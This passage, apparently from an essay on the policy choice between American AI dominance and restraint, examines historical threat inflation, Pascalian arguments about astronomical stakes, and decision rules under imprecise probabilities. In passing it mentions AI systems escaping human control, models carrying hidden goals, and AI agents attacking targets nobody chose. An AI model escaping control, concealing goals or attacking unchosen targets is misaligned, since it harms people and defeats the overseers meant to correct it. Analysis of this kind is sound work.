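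The panel's conclusions supported the arms build-up of the following years. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976. Claims about Soviet aims are harder to check than claims about bombers, but a 1995 study for the Pentagon drew on interviews with former Soviet officials and officers and found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

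It was reasonable to ask outsiders for a second opinion, given the record that Wohlstetter described. But Bush's panel on Soviet aims included no one who thought the official estimates too alarming, so it could correct only underestimates of the threat. A government seeking a second opinion on China's AI programme could make the same mistake by choosing only people who expect a race.

### How strategic myths spread

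The political scientist Jack Snyder developed a general explanation in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He wanted to know why great powers so often expand until they provoke a hostile coalition or exhaust themselves, even though the country as a whole loses by it. His answer has four steps:

1. A few groups, such as a navy, arms makers or colonial officials, gain a lot from expansion. The costs fall on everyone else, who each lose too little to organise against it.
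2. No single group is strong enough to control policy, so the groups trade favours. Each supports the others' projects, and together they commit the country to more than any of them wanted.
3. They need public support, so they argue that expansion makes the country safer. They are persuasive because they have better information than their critics, and often control what the public learns.
4. Over time, leaders and the public come to believe these arguments, and even the people who invented them may forget that they were propaganda.

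Germany before 1914 is one of Snyder's main cases. The navy and the steel industry wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The coalition that gave both groups what they wanted helped surround Germany with enemies.

Snyder found that the same myths recur. One is that a small loss will set off a chain of others. Another is that the rival will be unstoppable if it gets ahead but will back down if confronted now. The case for AI hegemony includes a similar pair of claims, that Beijing is determined to dominate the world and that it will accept American terms once it has clearly lost. Both can be true, since even a determined government may give in when it has no chance of winning, but each needs its own evidence.

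Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder when they compare the technology industry's lobbying over China with earlier cases of exaggerated threats. The missile gap fits Snyder's theory fairly well, because the Air Force had both something to gain and access to secret intelligence. Russell had neither, so the theory cannot explain his case. Snyder also expected democracies to be less vulnerable to exaggerated threats than Germany was, because voters who bear the costs can remove leaders and the press can expose weak arguments.

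### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. President George W. Bush used these claims to argue for war. His National Security Strategy of that year promised forces strong enough to discourage any rival from trying to match American power. It also stated that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", which is similar to Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine".

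American-led inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found only small numbers of old chemical shells. They concluded in 2004 that the country had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Some of the sources had plain motives. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who wanted asylum in Germany, invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein supplied other defectors. The agencies' motives are less clear. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them. Several governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had such weapons. Saddam, like Khrushchev, had a reason to mislead. He wanted Iran to fear him.

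The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) why public debate had not exposed the errors. He gave several reasons:

- **Framing.** Leaders could present the issue as a choice between war and a future attack on America, which made containment look like doing nothing.
- **Control of intelligence.** The White House could publish alarming findings and keep doubts secret.
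- **Presidential authority.** People trust a president on foreign threats more than they trust outside critics.
- **Weak opposition.** The press, independent experts and the Democratic Party did little to challenge the claims.
- **The shock of 11 September 2001.** After the attacks, the public was less sceptical of warnings.

A dispute about aluminium tubes shows how control of intelligence worked. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely meant for ordinary rockets. The secret estimate recorded their dissent, but the public version mentioned only that "some" people disagreed. International inspectors rejected the centrifuge theory before the invasion, but their finding did not prevent it.

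Kaufmann's account is better at explaining why the error lasted than how it began. A freer debate would probably have discredited the nuclear claim, because public evidence contradicted it. It might not have ended the belief in chemical weapons, because nobody outside Iraq could prove that Iraq had none.

### Threats that turned out larger

Officials who treated every warning as exaggerated would have made serious mistakes too. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, had expected the American monopoly to last up to 20 years. He had reason to be proud of how hard the project was to copy, and had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore.

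Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who oversaw wartime research, made a far better estimate. In 1944 they told the secretary of war that another country could catch up in three or four years, which was nearly right, and they used this estimate to argue for restraint through international control.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to reconcile with the case for restraint. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,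 defected to Britain in 1989.

The case gives some support to Aschenbrenner's distrust of treaties, because the Soviet Union signed one, broke it on a huge scale and kept most of this secret for more than 15 years. But the treaty had no inspectors, so the case does not show that a treaty with inspections would fail as badly. The secret programme also did not give the Soviet Union anything like dominance, though a hidden AI project could be much more dangerous if a short lead really is decisive.

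After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American intelligence had believed. Analysts who remembered this were determined not to miss the danger again. This contributed to their overestimate in 2002, when they read ambiguous evidence in the most alarming way.

### Applying the cases to AI

These cases are not a random sample, because historians write about spectacular errors and few people remember a warning that was roughly right and led to a sensible response. A handful of failures cannot show how often warnings about a rival are exaggerated, or whether sources with a stake in the outcome exaggerate more often than neutral ones. Finding out would require collecting every official estimate of a certain kind, such as all forecasts of foreign missile forces since 1945, and comparing them with later counts.

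A wrong estimate can also lead to a good policy. After the missile gap scare, the United States put some of its new missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, where a surprise attack could not easily destroy them. These missiles may have made both sides less tempted to strike first. The scare may also have made the arms race worse, and we can't work out which effect was larger just from knowing that the estimate was wrong.

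Mistaken estimates are harder to correct for AI than for missiles. A satellite could photograph every launch site in the Soviet Union, and the argument about missile numbers ended within months. Satellites can also find large data centres, but a photograph does not show whether the computers inside are running a shopping site or training a system that could design weapons. Even with a complete count of China's chips, people could still disagree about what its researchers could do with them.

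Private companies also hold much of the evidence about AI. Allison points out that governments employed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI experts work for private companies. During the missile gap debate, the CIA had the same intelligence as the Air Force and could check its figures. Officials who want to check a company's claim about its newest model often depend on that company for access. Like the groups Snyder describes, the leading AI companies have both a vested interest and an information advantage.

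Chinese AI is in one respect easier to judge than Soviet missiles were, because many Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and test, while the Soviet Union hid its missiles. An American laboratory can measure how good the published models are, although it cannot know what the developers have kept back.

The time it takes to correct an estimate may matter most. Belief in the missile gap lasted four years, and no one fired a missile because of it. If advanced AI gives its first owner lasting control, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 35 may cause harm before anyone can check it.

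## Small probabilities multiplied by very large stakes

If the first owner of advanced AI could keep control permanently, the choice between AI hegemony and restraint would affect everyone who lives afterwards, possibly an enormous number of people. Even a tiny change in probability, multiplied by that many lives, can outweigh any harm a policy does today. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascalian, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal.

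### The wager and the mugging

Pascal argued that a doubter should try to believe in God. If God exists, a believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, she loses only a few earthly pleasures. Any chance above zero of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the doubter thinks God is.

The usual reply to Pascal's wager is the many gods objection. There might instead be a god who punishes Christians, or one who rewards honest doubters, and a small chance of either has infinite expected value too. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did.

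In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, and Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger would have promised more. Every number in the story is finite, so Pascal cannot avoid this result by rejecting infinite values.

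Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with the future of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save the human race. He says the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the only vaccine against a coming plague. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion (10^15) for both. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, would add up to 10^16 lives. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

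### Ten billion lives from one chance in a million

The same figure of 10^16 future lives can turn a weak argument for AI hegemony into an overwhelming one. Suppose American dominance would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That cut would be worth 10 billion expected lives, more than the 8 billion or so people alive today. By this reasoning, a war that killed half of them would be acceptable if it secured that dominance. Likewise, if permanent tyranny would destroy half the value of every future life, cutting its probability by one in a million would be worth 5 billion expected lives.

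Advocates of hegemony rarely write out this sum. But Aschenbrenner warns that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and a reader who accepts stakes that large needs only a small probability to complete the argument. Some estimates of the stakes are far larger than 10^16. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Even if that estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would be worth 10^30 expected lives.

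A critic might reply that the same bid for dominance would raise the risk by two in a million, because a race leaves less time for safety research. If she is right, the policy loses 20 billion expected lives. An official who cannot tell which claim is true might assign a probability of p to the advocate's claim and 1 − p to the critic's. The expected cut in risk, in millionths, is then p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is more than two thirds. Lowering p from 70 to 60 per cent changes the expected result from a billion lives saved to 2 billion lost.

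No evidence could settle such a dispute. If the risk of extinction is about 10 per cent under either policy, distinguishing the two claims by the usual statistical standard would require running history about 80 billion times with a bid for dominance and about as many times without one.

### When small chances cancel

Hiller and Hasan (2023) adapt the many gods objection to Pascal's mugging in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. For all Pascal knows, another visitor with magical powers will reward him for keeping his wallet. The mugger mentions one remote possibility but not the opposite one. Once Pascal notices both, they cancel, and he can decide on ordinary grounds.

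Balfour's mugger replies that even if a catastrophic story exists for every action, the stories needn't be equally likely, and with stakes this high the smallest difference in probability decides which action is better. Hiller and Hasan accept that some small chances don't cancel out. For example, stepping away from a possible attacker lowers the chance of being hit, and no matching story makes stepping away just as dangerous.

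The two claims about dominance are not symmetrical either. Each rests on a mechanism that has some support. A secure leader could spend time on safety, and a leader under threat may cut that time. An official therefore has no good reason to assume that the two effects cancel exactly, but she can't estimate them precisely enough, to within a few millionths, to tell which is larger. Some precautions, such as testing a model for hidden goals before releasing it, are closer to stepping away from an attacker, because it is hard to see how they would make extinction more likely. A bid for hegemony, by contrast, affects the chances of war, haste and tyranny all at once.

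Hiller and Hasan also argue that the mugger's request is evidence against him, since someone with unlimited powers would have little need for his victim's money. This argument doesn't apply as neatly to AI, because a contractor who says that the survival of freedom depends on his project would need public money even if he were right. But a contractor who was wrong would ask for it too, and he could make the stakes sound as large as he liked without penalty. The size of the disaster he describes should therefore not make his estimate of its probability more credible.

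### Whether the label fits

Critics sometimes dismiss the argument for a policy by calling it a Pascal's mugging. On one reading, that label is wrong for AI catastrophe, because survey estimates of its probability, such as medians of 5 or 25 per cent, are far above the one-in-a-quadrillion chances typical of a Pascal's mugging. Someone who thinks a building has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing has an ordinary reason to leave it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly compares work on such dangers to voting in an election, which few people regard as a Pascal's mugging.

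The other reading starts from what a policy changes. A voter's candidate might have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but one vote alters it only minutely. Tarsney shows that the difference between a small probability and a small change in a middling one matters less than it seems. Here is his comparison with simple numbers:

- **A small probability.** You can save one person for certain, or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a million people who will otherwise die.
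- **A small change.** The million people already have about an even chance of survival. You can save one other person for certain, or raise the million's chance by two in a million.

In both cases the gamble saves two lives in expectation instead of one. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds it fanatical in the first case will also find it fanatical in the second.

The label therefore depends on how much difference the policy makes and on how many lives its advocate counts. One can test an argument by taking the future lives out, as in this table:

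| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives, counting people alive today | Expected lives, counting 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 320 million | 400 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in a quadrillion | Almost none | 10 |

The four-point difference comes from the worked example of expected losses, where dominance lowered the chance of catastrophic misalignment from 12 to 8 per cent. An analyst with good grounds for that figure can make her case without counting future generations, and her argument is not Pascalian. Suppose instead that a policy cut the chance of catastrophic misalignment by only one in a million and added one percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people. The added risk of war would mean a million expected deaths, far more than the 8,000 expected lives the policy would save among people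 alive today. With future lives included, the policy's expected benefit looks 10,000 times as large as the expected harm from the war.

Counting the whole future also changes the calculation for an analyst who believes in large differences. In the worked example, the harm from misalignment was set at 100, and dominance had to lower the probability of misalignment by more than 1.6 percentage points to make up for its other harms. If the harm from misalignment were 100 million, that threshold would fall to 1.6 in a hundred million. War and foreign domination would then hardly count, and the verdict would depend almost entirely on whether dominance made misalignment slightly more or less likely.

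### How much of the future a policy can save

The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last a billion years. Balfour's Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance that some later catastrophe will end the human race first. That cuts the value of the pint from ten lives to a tenth of one.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops a stronger version of this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). A simple form of his model has three steps:

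1. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r.
2. A policy cuts this century's risk by a small amount d, which gives humanity an additional chance d of getting through the century.
3. If humanity does get through, it can expect 1/r centuries on average, including this one. The policy is therefore worth d × v/r.

If each century has a billion lives and a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by one in a million is worth 5,000 lives instead of 10 billion. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only a billion lives, or one century's worth. Thorstad's result is awkward for pessimists because the more dangerous they think every century will be, the less a given cut in this century's risk is worth.

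The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. An advocate of hegemony might add that a dominant democracy with an aligned superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes. That is possible, but it is an additional and very demanding forecast. For the expected future to reach 10^16 lives at a billion per century, the average risk of extinction would have to fall below about one in ten million per century and stay there for millions of centuries. Nobody has evidence about how any government or machine would perform over such a period.

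### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Even with reliable numbers, it would be unclear whether a government should stake everything on a tiny chance. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny probability of a sufficiently large good is always better than a certain but modest one. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Russell (2021) states the equivalent view for disasters, that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

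Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism although he finds it counterintuitive. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that has a tiny chance of letting blissful life continue for ever in the distant future. Fanaticism favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson responds to the objection that this is counterintuitive by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

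His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why every theory has implausible implications. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8 per cent, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. After 50,000 exchanges, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and she dies that night.

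Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do at least one of these things:

- **Be reckless.** It approves all the exchanges, and so prefers an almost worthless ticket to a certain year of life.
- **Be timid.** At some point it allows her to refuse any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a tiny loss of probability.
- **Give up transitivity.** It says that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

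One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that additional good lives eventually add almost nothing. An official who capped the value of the future at 100 times that of everyone alive today would value a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk at 800,000 lives instead of 10 billion. But if the limit applies to the whole of history, the value of saving future people depends on how close the world already is to the limit. The right AI policy could then depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, an objection that Wilkinson adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can be even less plausible, because additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

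Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero. Hiller and Hasan describe a problem with this approach, which is that any large risk can be divided into small ones. If an AI system could escape control in 10,000 different ways, each with one chance in 100,000, the total risk would be about 10 per cent, but an official who applied Buffon's threshold to each one separately would ignore them all.

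She could avoid this by adding the risks up first, but then the rule would not help her with hegemony. Cutting a 10 per cent risk by one in a million leaves 9.9999 per cent, and both figures are far above Buffon's threshold. Tarsney points out that a theory that ignores small probabilities or limits value can still give enormous weight to small changes in middling probabilities, and he thinks nearly every practical case is of that kind. He shows that a complete ban on such trade-offs conflicts with very plausible principles of rational choice. He prefers a middle position on which reason may leave some of these options unranked.

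None of this shows an advocate of hegemony whether a bid for dominance raises or lowers the risk. Even a convinced fanatic needs to know that, because if he gets the direction wrong, his theory will lead him to make enormous sacrifices for the more dangerous policy.

### The one per cent doctrine

Governments have sometimes given small probabilities more weight than a fanatic would. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

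Cheney's rule treats a 1 per cent chance of harm as a certainty, whereas an expected-value calculation would multiply the harm by 0.01. If a bomb would kill a million people, a 1 per cent chance of it means 10,000 expected deaths. A military response that killed 200,000 people would be far worse than that, but it looks justified if the bomb is treated as certain. The stakes here are not astronomical, and the error comes entirely from ignoring the probability. Many respondents in a study that Wilkinson cites made the reverse mistake when they judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

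The idea behind Cheney's remark, that a government cannot wait for proof of a nuclear plot, is defensible. But a 1 per cent chance is a good reason to investigate, which does little harm compared with war. A government that treats a 1 per cent chance as a certainty also has no reason to change its response when new evidence lowers the probability from 60 to 5 per cent. That would have mattered a year later, when officials were judging the intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

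Applied to AI, the doctrine requires Washington both to race and not to race. There is surely at least a 1 per cent chance that China will gain lasting control of the world through AI if the United States holds back, and there is also at least a 1 per cent chance that racing will end in losing control of AI. An official who follows the doctrine will act on whichever danger she hears about first, just as Pascal responds only to the mugger who happens to approach him.

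### Better dead than Red

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "Better dead than Red" reasoning might lead officials to accept a double-digit risk. They contrast this with a limit from 1945. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below his limit, and the test went ahead.

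A 10 per cent risk is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. The danger accumulates when several countries each take such a gamble. Two independent gambles at 10 per cent give a 19 per cent chance of disaster, and five give 41 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues think even 10 per cent would be optimistic for a country that let AI systems improve themselves at full speed, because they consider a loss of control highly likely in that case.

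Accepting the gamble implies a judgement about how bad a rival's dominance would be. If that dominance is otherwise certain, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth taking only if dominance is at least a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning, its dominance must be at least half as bad. The "better dead" view goes further and ranks foreign rule as worse than extinction, which would justify any risk of losing control if taking it were certain to prevent foreign rule.

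Counting future lives makes this judgement much harder to defend unless the tyranny lasts. Suppose a rival ruled for 200 years and made every life in that time worthless. At a billion lives per century, the loss would be 2 billion lives. With 10^16 lives at stake, a 10 per cent risk of extinction is an expected loss of 10^15 lives, which is 500,000 times as many. An advocate who counts all future lives in his favour therefore has to show that the dictatorship would last for a large part of that future. Aschenbrenner's point that machines would not rebel or join a coup is a reason to expect a long dictatorship, but it falls well short of showing that one would last for hundreds of millions of years.

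The same arithmetic makes Compton's limit look reckless, since a three-in-a-million chance of losing 10^16 future lives is an expected loss of 30 billion lives. Anyone who takes this calculation seriously would have had to forbid the atomic test at that level of risk, unless the test reduced some other danger to humanity by more.

### The same sum in the case for a halt

Opponents of AI hegemony can argue in this way too. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence could do so much harm that it would be foolish to ignore warnings about it, even if they are probably unfounded. A warning could be "probably unfounded" whether the danger has a 30 per cent chance of being real or a one in a billion chance. But they also point to surveys and to the many leading experts who are worried, so their argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Someone who wanted to halt AI solely because of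 the potential harm would be reasoning as Balfour's stranger does.

Such an argument would hide the harm a halt could do. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 60 million lives would be lost. If only people alive today count, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. A person who accepts the higher survey estimates might reasonably believe that it would. If the calculation includes 10^16 future lives, a cut of slightly more than six in a billion would be enough. But by the same calculation, the halt would be a disaster if a less careful country carried on during it and raised the risk by six in a billion.

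## Rules for choosing when probabilities cannot be trusted

An official may have to choose between dominance and restraint even if nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment to within ten percentage points. Some philosophers and economists think she should settle on a best guess and use it to calculate expected losses. Others think she may use a range of probabilities. She then needs a different rule for choosing, because dominance may have the lower expected loss at one end of the range and restraint at the other.

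### One number or a range

Bayesians hold that a rational person assigns a single probability to every event that matters to a decision, and revises it as evidence arrives. The philosopher John Broome applies this view to climate policy. He accepts that the evidence does not settle all the probabilities, but his advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values" and then maximise expected value (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad 2022, *Tough enough?*).

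One practical argument for single numbers is that people can track and check them. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. A commentator who only called an invasion "possible" could have claimed to be right whatever happened.

The best-known theoretical argument is about betting. Suppose an official will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if China builds superintelligence by 2040, and $60 for another that pays $100 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells her both takes $120 and pays out $100, so she loses $20 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. She can rule it out only if her prices follow the laws of probability, which here means they add up to $100.

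The Dutch book argument assumes that a bettor has one price at which she would either buy or sell each ticket. If she puts the chance of an event at between 10 and 80 per cent, she can pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, sell it for no less than $80, and refuse every offer in between. No bookmaker can then guarantee himself a profit. The philosopher Seamus Bradley criticises Dutch book arguments, among others, in a thesis that defends using sets of probabilities.

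However, her caution can lead her to turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). The first wins $15 if an event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second reverses these terms. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. The official might refuse each bet separately, because the first loses money on average if the chance of the event is 80 per cent, and the second does if it is 10 per cent. She could avoid this by considering the bets together, but governments rarely see all their future choices at once.

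The case for ranges goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed how the difference affects choices. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences, because red and black would each need a chance below one half. The preferences make sense for someone who thinks either colour might make up, say, 30 to 70 per cent of the second urn and wants to guard against the worst case.

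A Bayesian can reply that the official can reduce a range to a single number by saying how plausible she finds each part of it. If she gives equal weight to every value from 4 to 20 per cent, her probability is 12 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this objection to the statistician Leonard Savage. Defenders of ranges answer that she may have no grounds for equal weights or any others. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, argues that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so a probability may stay imprecise. A range therefore seems to describe an honest estimate of m, the probability of catastrophic misalignment, better than a single number does. But the official still has to choose a policy, and defenders of ranges disagree about how she should do so.

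### The example with ranges

The worked example of expected losses assigned a loss of 100 to misalignment, 20 to war, 40 to a rival's dominance and 10 to one's own nation's hegemony. If the probability of misalignment, m, may lie anywhere from 4 to 20 per cent under either policy, and all the other probabilities stay as they were, the expected loss is between 12.2 and 28.2 for dominance and between 10.6 and 26.6 for restraint.

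In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the maxmin rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over all the admissible probabilities is highest. The official's figures are losses, so she compares the largest expected loss under each policy and chooses restraint, where it is smaller, at 26.6.

She might instead want to avoid a choice she would later regret. The regret of a policy is its loss minus the loss of the best available alternative, and the minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret for dominance is largest if m is 20 per cent under dominance and would have been 4 per cent under restraint, which gives 28.2 − 10.6, or 17.6. The largest regret for restraint is 26.6 − 12.2, or 14.4, so she again chooses restraint.

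Suppose everything else stays the same, but someone persuades her that m could be as high as 25 per cent under restraint, perhaps because a secret project might escape inspection and cut its safety work.

| Standard | Dominance | Restraint, m up to 20% | Restraint, m up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expected loss | 28.2 | 26.6 | 31.6 |
| Largest regret | 17.6 | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| Loss with equal weight on each value of m | 20.2 | 18.6 | 21.1 |

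Both rules now favour dominance. So does the Bayesian calculation in the last row, if the official forms her best guess by averaging over the range. The maxmin rule switches to dominance once the upper bound for restraint passes 21.6 per cent, and the other two switch once it passes 23.2 per cent.

The result therefore depends on the bound with the least evidence behind it. Forecasters can at least argue about which values of m are typical, but the highest admissible value depends on what somebody can imagine and make sound plausible. A contractor who favours dominance can change the result by paying for one alarming study of a treaty that collapses, without changing anyone's view of the likely outcome. A critic can answer with an equally alarming study of a race. If she raises the upper bound for dominance to 25 per cent as well, both rules again lead to restraint.

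Officials could limit this contest by setting one standard of evidence for probability bounds, for both policies, before anyone calculates a result. Mogensen and Thorstad object to the maxmin rule because it judges a policy by the most extreme probabilities and ignores how the policy performs on moderate ones.

The ranges also don't show that the two values of m are connected. If alignment is very hard, m is high under both policies, and if it is easy, m is low under both. If the two values were always equal, dominance would lose 1.6 more than restraint at every point in the range, and each of these rules would favour restraint, even though m would be as uncertain as before. Separate ranges for the two policies leave out the gap between the values, which also decided the single-number example.

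### When the rule leaves both policies open

Maximality, a more modest rule, rejects an option only if some other option is better on every admissible probability. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* credits it to the economist Amartya Sen. Dominance is better if m is 4 per cent under dominance and 20 per cent under restraint, and restraint is better if the figures are reversed. Since neither policy is better on every admissible probability, the official may choose either, with or without the higher bound of 25 per cent.

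This verdict accurately reflects what the evidence supports, and an interested party can't change it by moving one bound a few points. But it doesn't help her decide. If her department would gain a larger budget from dominance, a rule that permits both policies will in practice lead to the one her department prefers.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) contrasts maxmin and maximality with a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows only options that are best on at least one admissible probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also compares these rules. All three rules reject an option if another beats it on every admissible probability, but they can differ on whether to allow a compromise option.

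Suppose there are only two possible theories. Under the first, having a lead provides protection, so m is 4 per cent under dominance and 20 per cent under restraint. Under the second, racing creates danger, so the two figures are reversed. A third policy, such as keeping a modest lead while negotiating common limits, has an expected loss of 20 under either theory.

| Policy | Loss if a lead protects | Loss if a race endangers |
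|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 12.2 | 28.2 |
| Restraint | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Compromise | 20 | 20 |

The maxmin rule picks the compromise because its worst loss is by far the smallest. Maximality also permits it, but E-admissibility forbids it because, whatever weight the official gives each theory, either dominance or restraint has an expected loss of 19.4 or less. Someone who thinks she must back the theory she finds more likely will consider the compromise a mistake. It looks much better to someone who thinks nobody has grounds for any particular weights, which may be one reason politicians so often choose a middle course.

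### Precaution for both sides

Governments often express caution through a precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require action whenever serious harm is possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risk.

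The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the idea precise in 2006, using conditions suggested by John Rawls. As Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, Gardiner would choose the option with the best worst outcome only if four conditions hold. Advocates of restraint and of dominance can both claim to meet them:

| Condition | For restraint | For dominance |
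|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence | The chance of losing control in a race is unknown | The chance that China would break an agreement is unknown |
| Gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little | Faster growth is worth little beside survival | Better relations with Beijing are worth little beside freedom |
| The rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome | A race could end in extinction | Restraint could end in permanent dictatorship |
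| The feared outcome is realistic | AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody chose | The Communist Party has a record of repression |

Each side gets the answer it wants by naming a different worst case. Strictly, neither has met the conditions, because the cautious option must also guarantee a minimum that people can accept. Humans could lose control of AI under either policy, so neither guarantees even survival. If only the worst outcomes are compared, the two policies tie, each with a loss of 100.

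Defenders of precaution reply to Sunstein that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equally large. On climate policy, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon compares a runaway release of methane that makes the Earth barely habitable with the worst result of cutting emissions needlessly, which is wasted money. The reply works less well for AI hegemony, because advocates on each side can describe a catastrophe that follows from the other's policy. It works well for smaller measures such as testing a new model for hidden goals, where an unnecessary precaution wastes only some money and a few weeks.

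Some philosophers doubt that precaution can be a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim to have captured the central cases and points to the varied cautious practices in navigation.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

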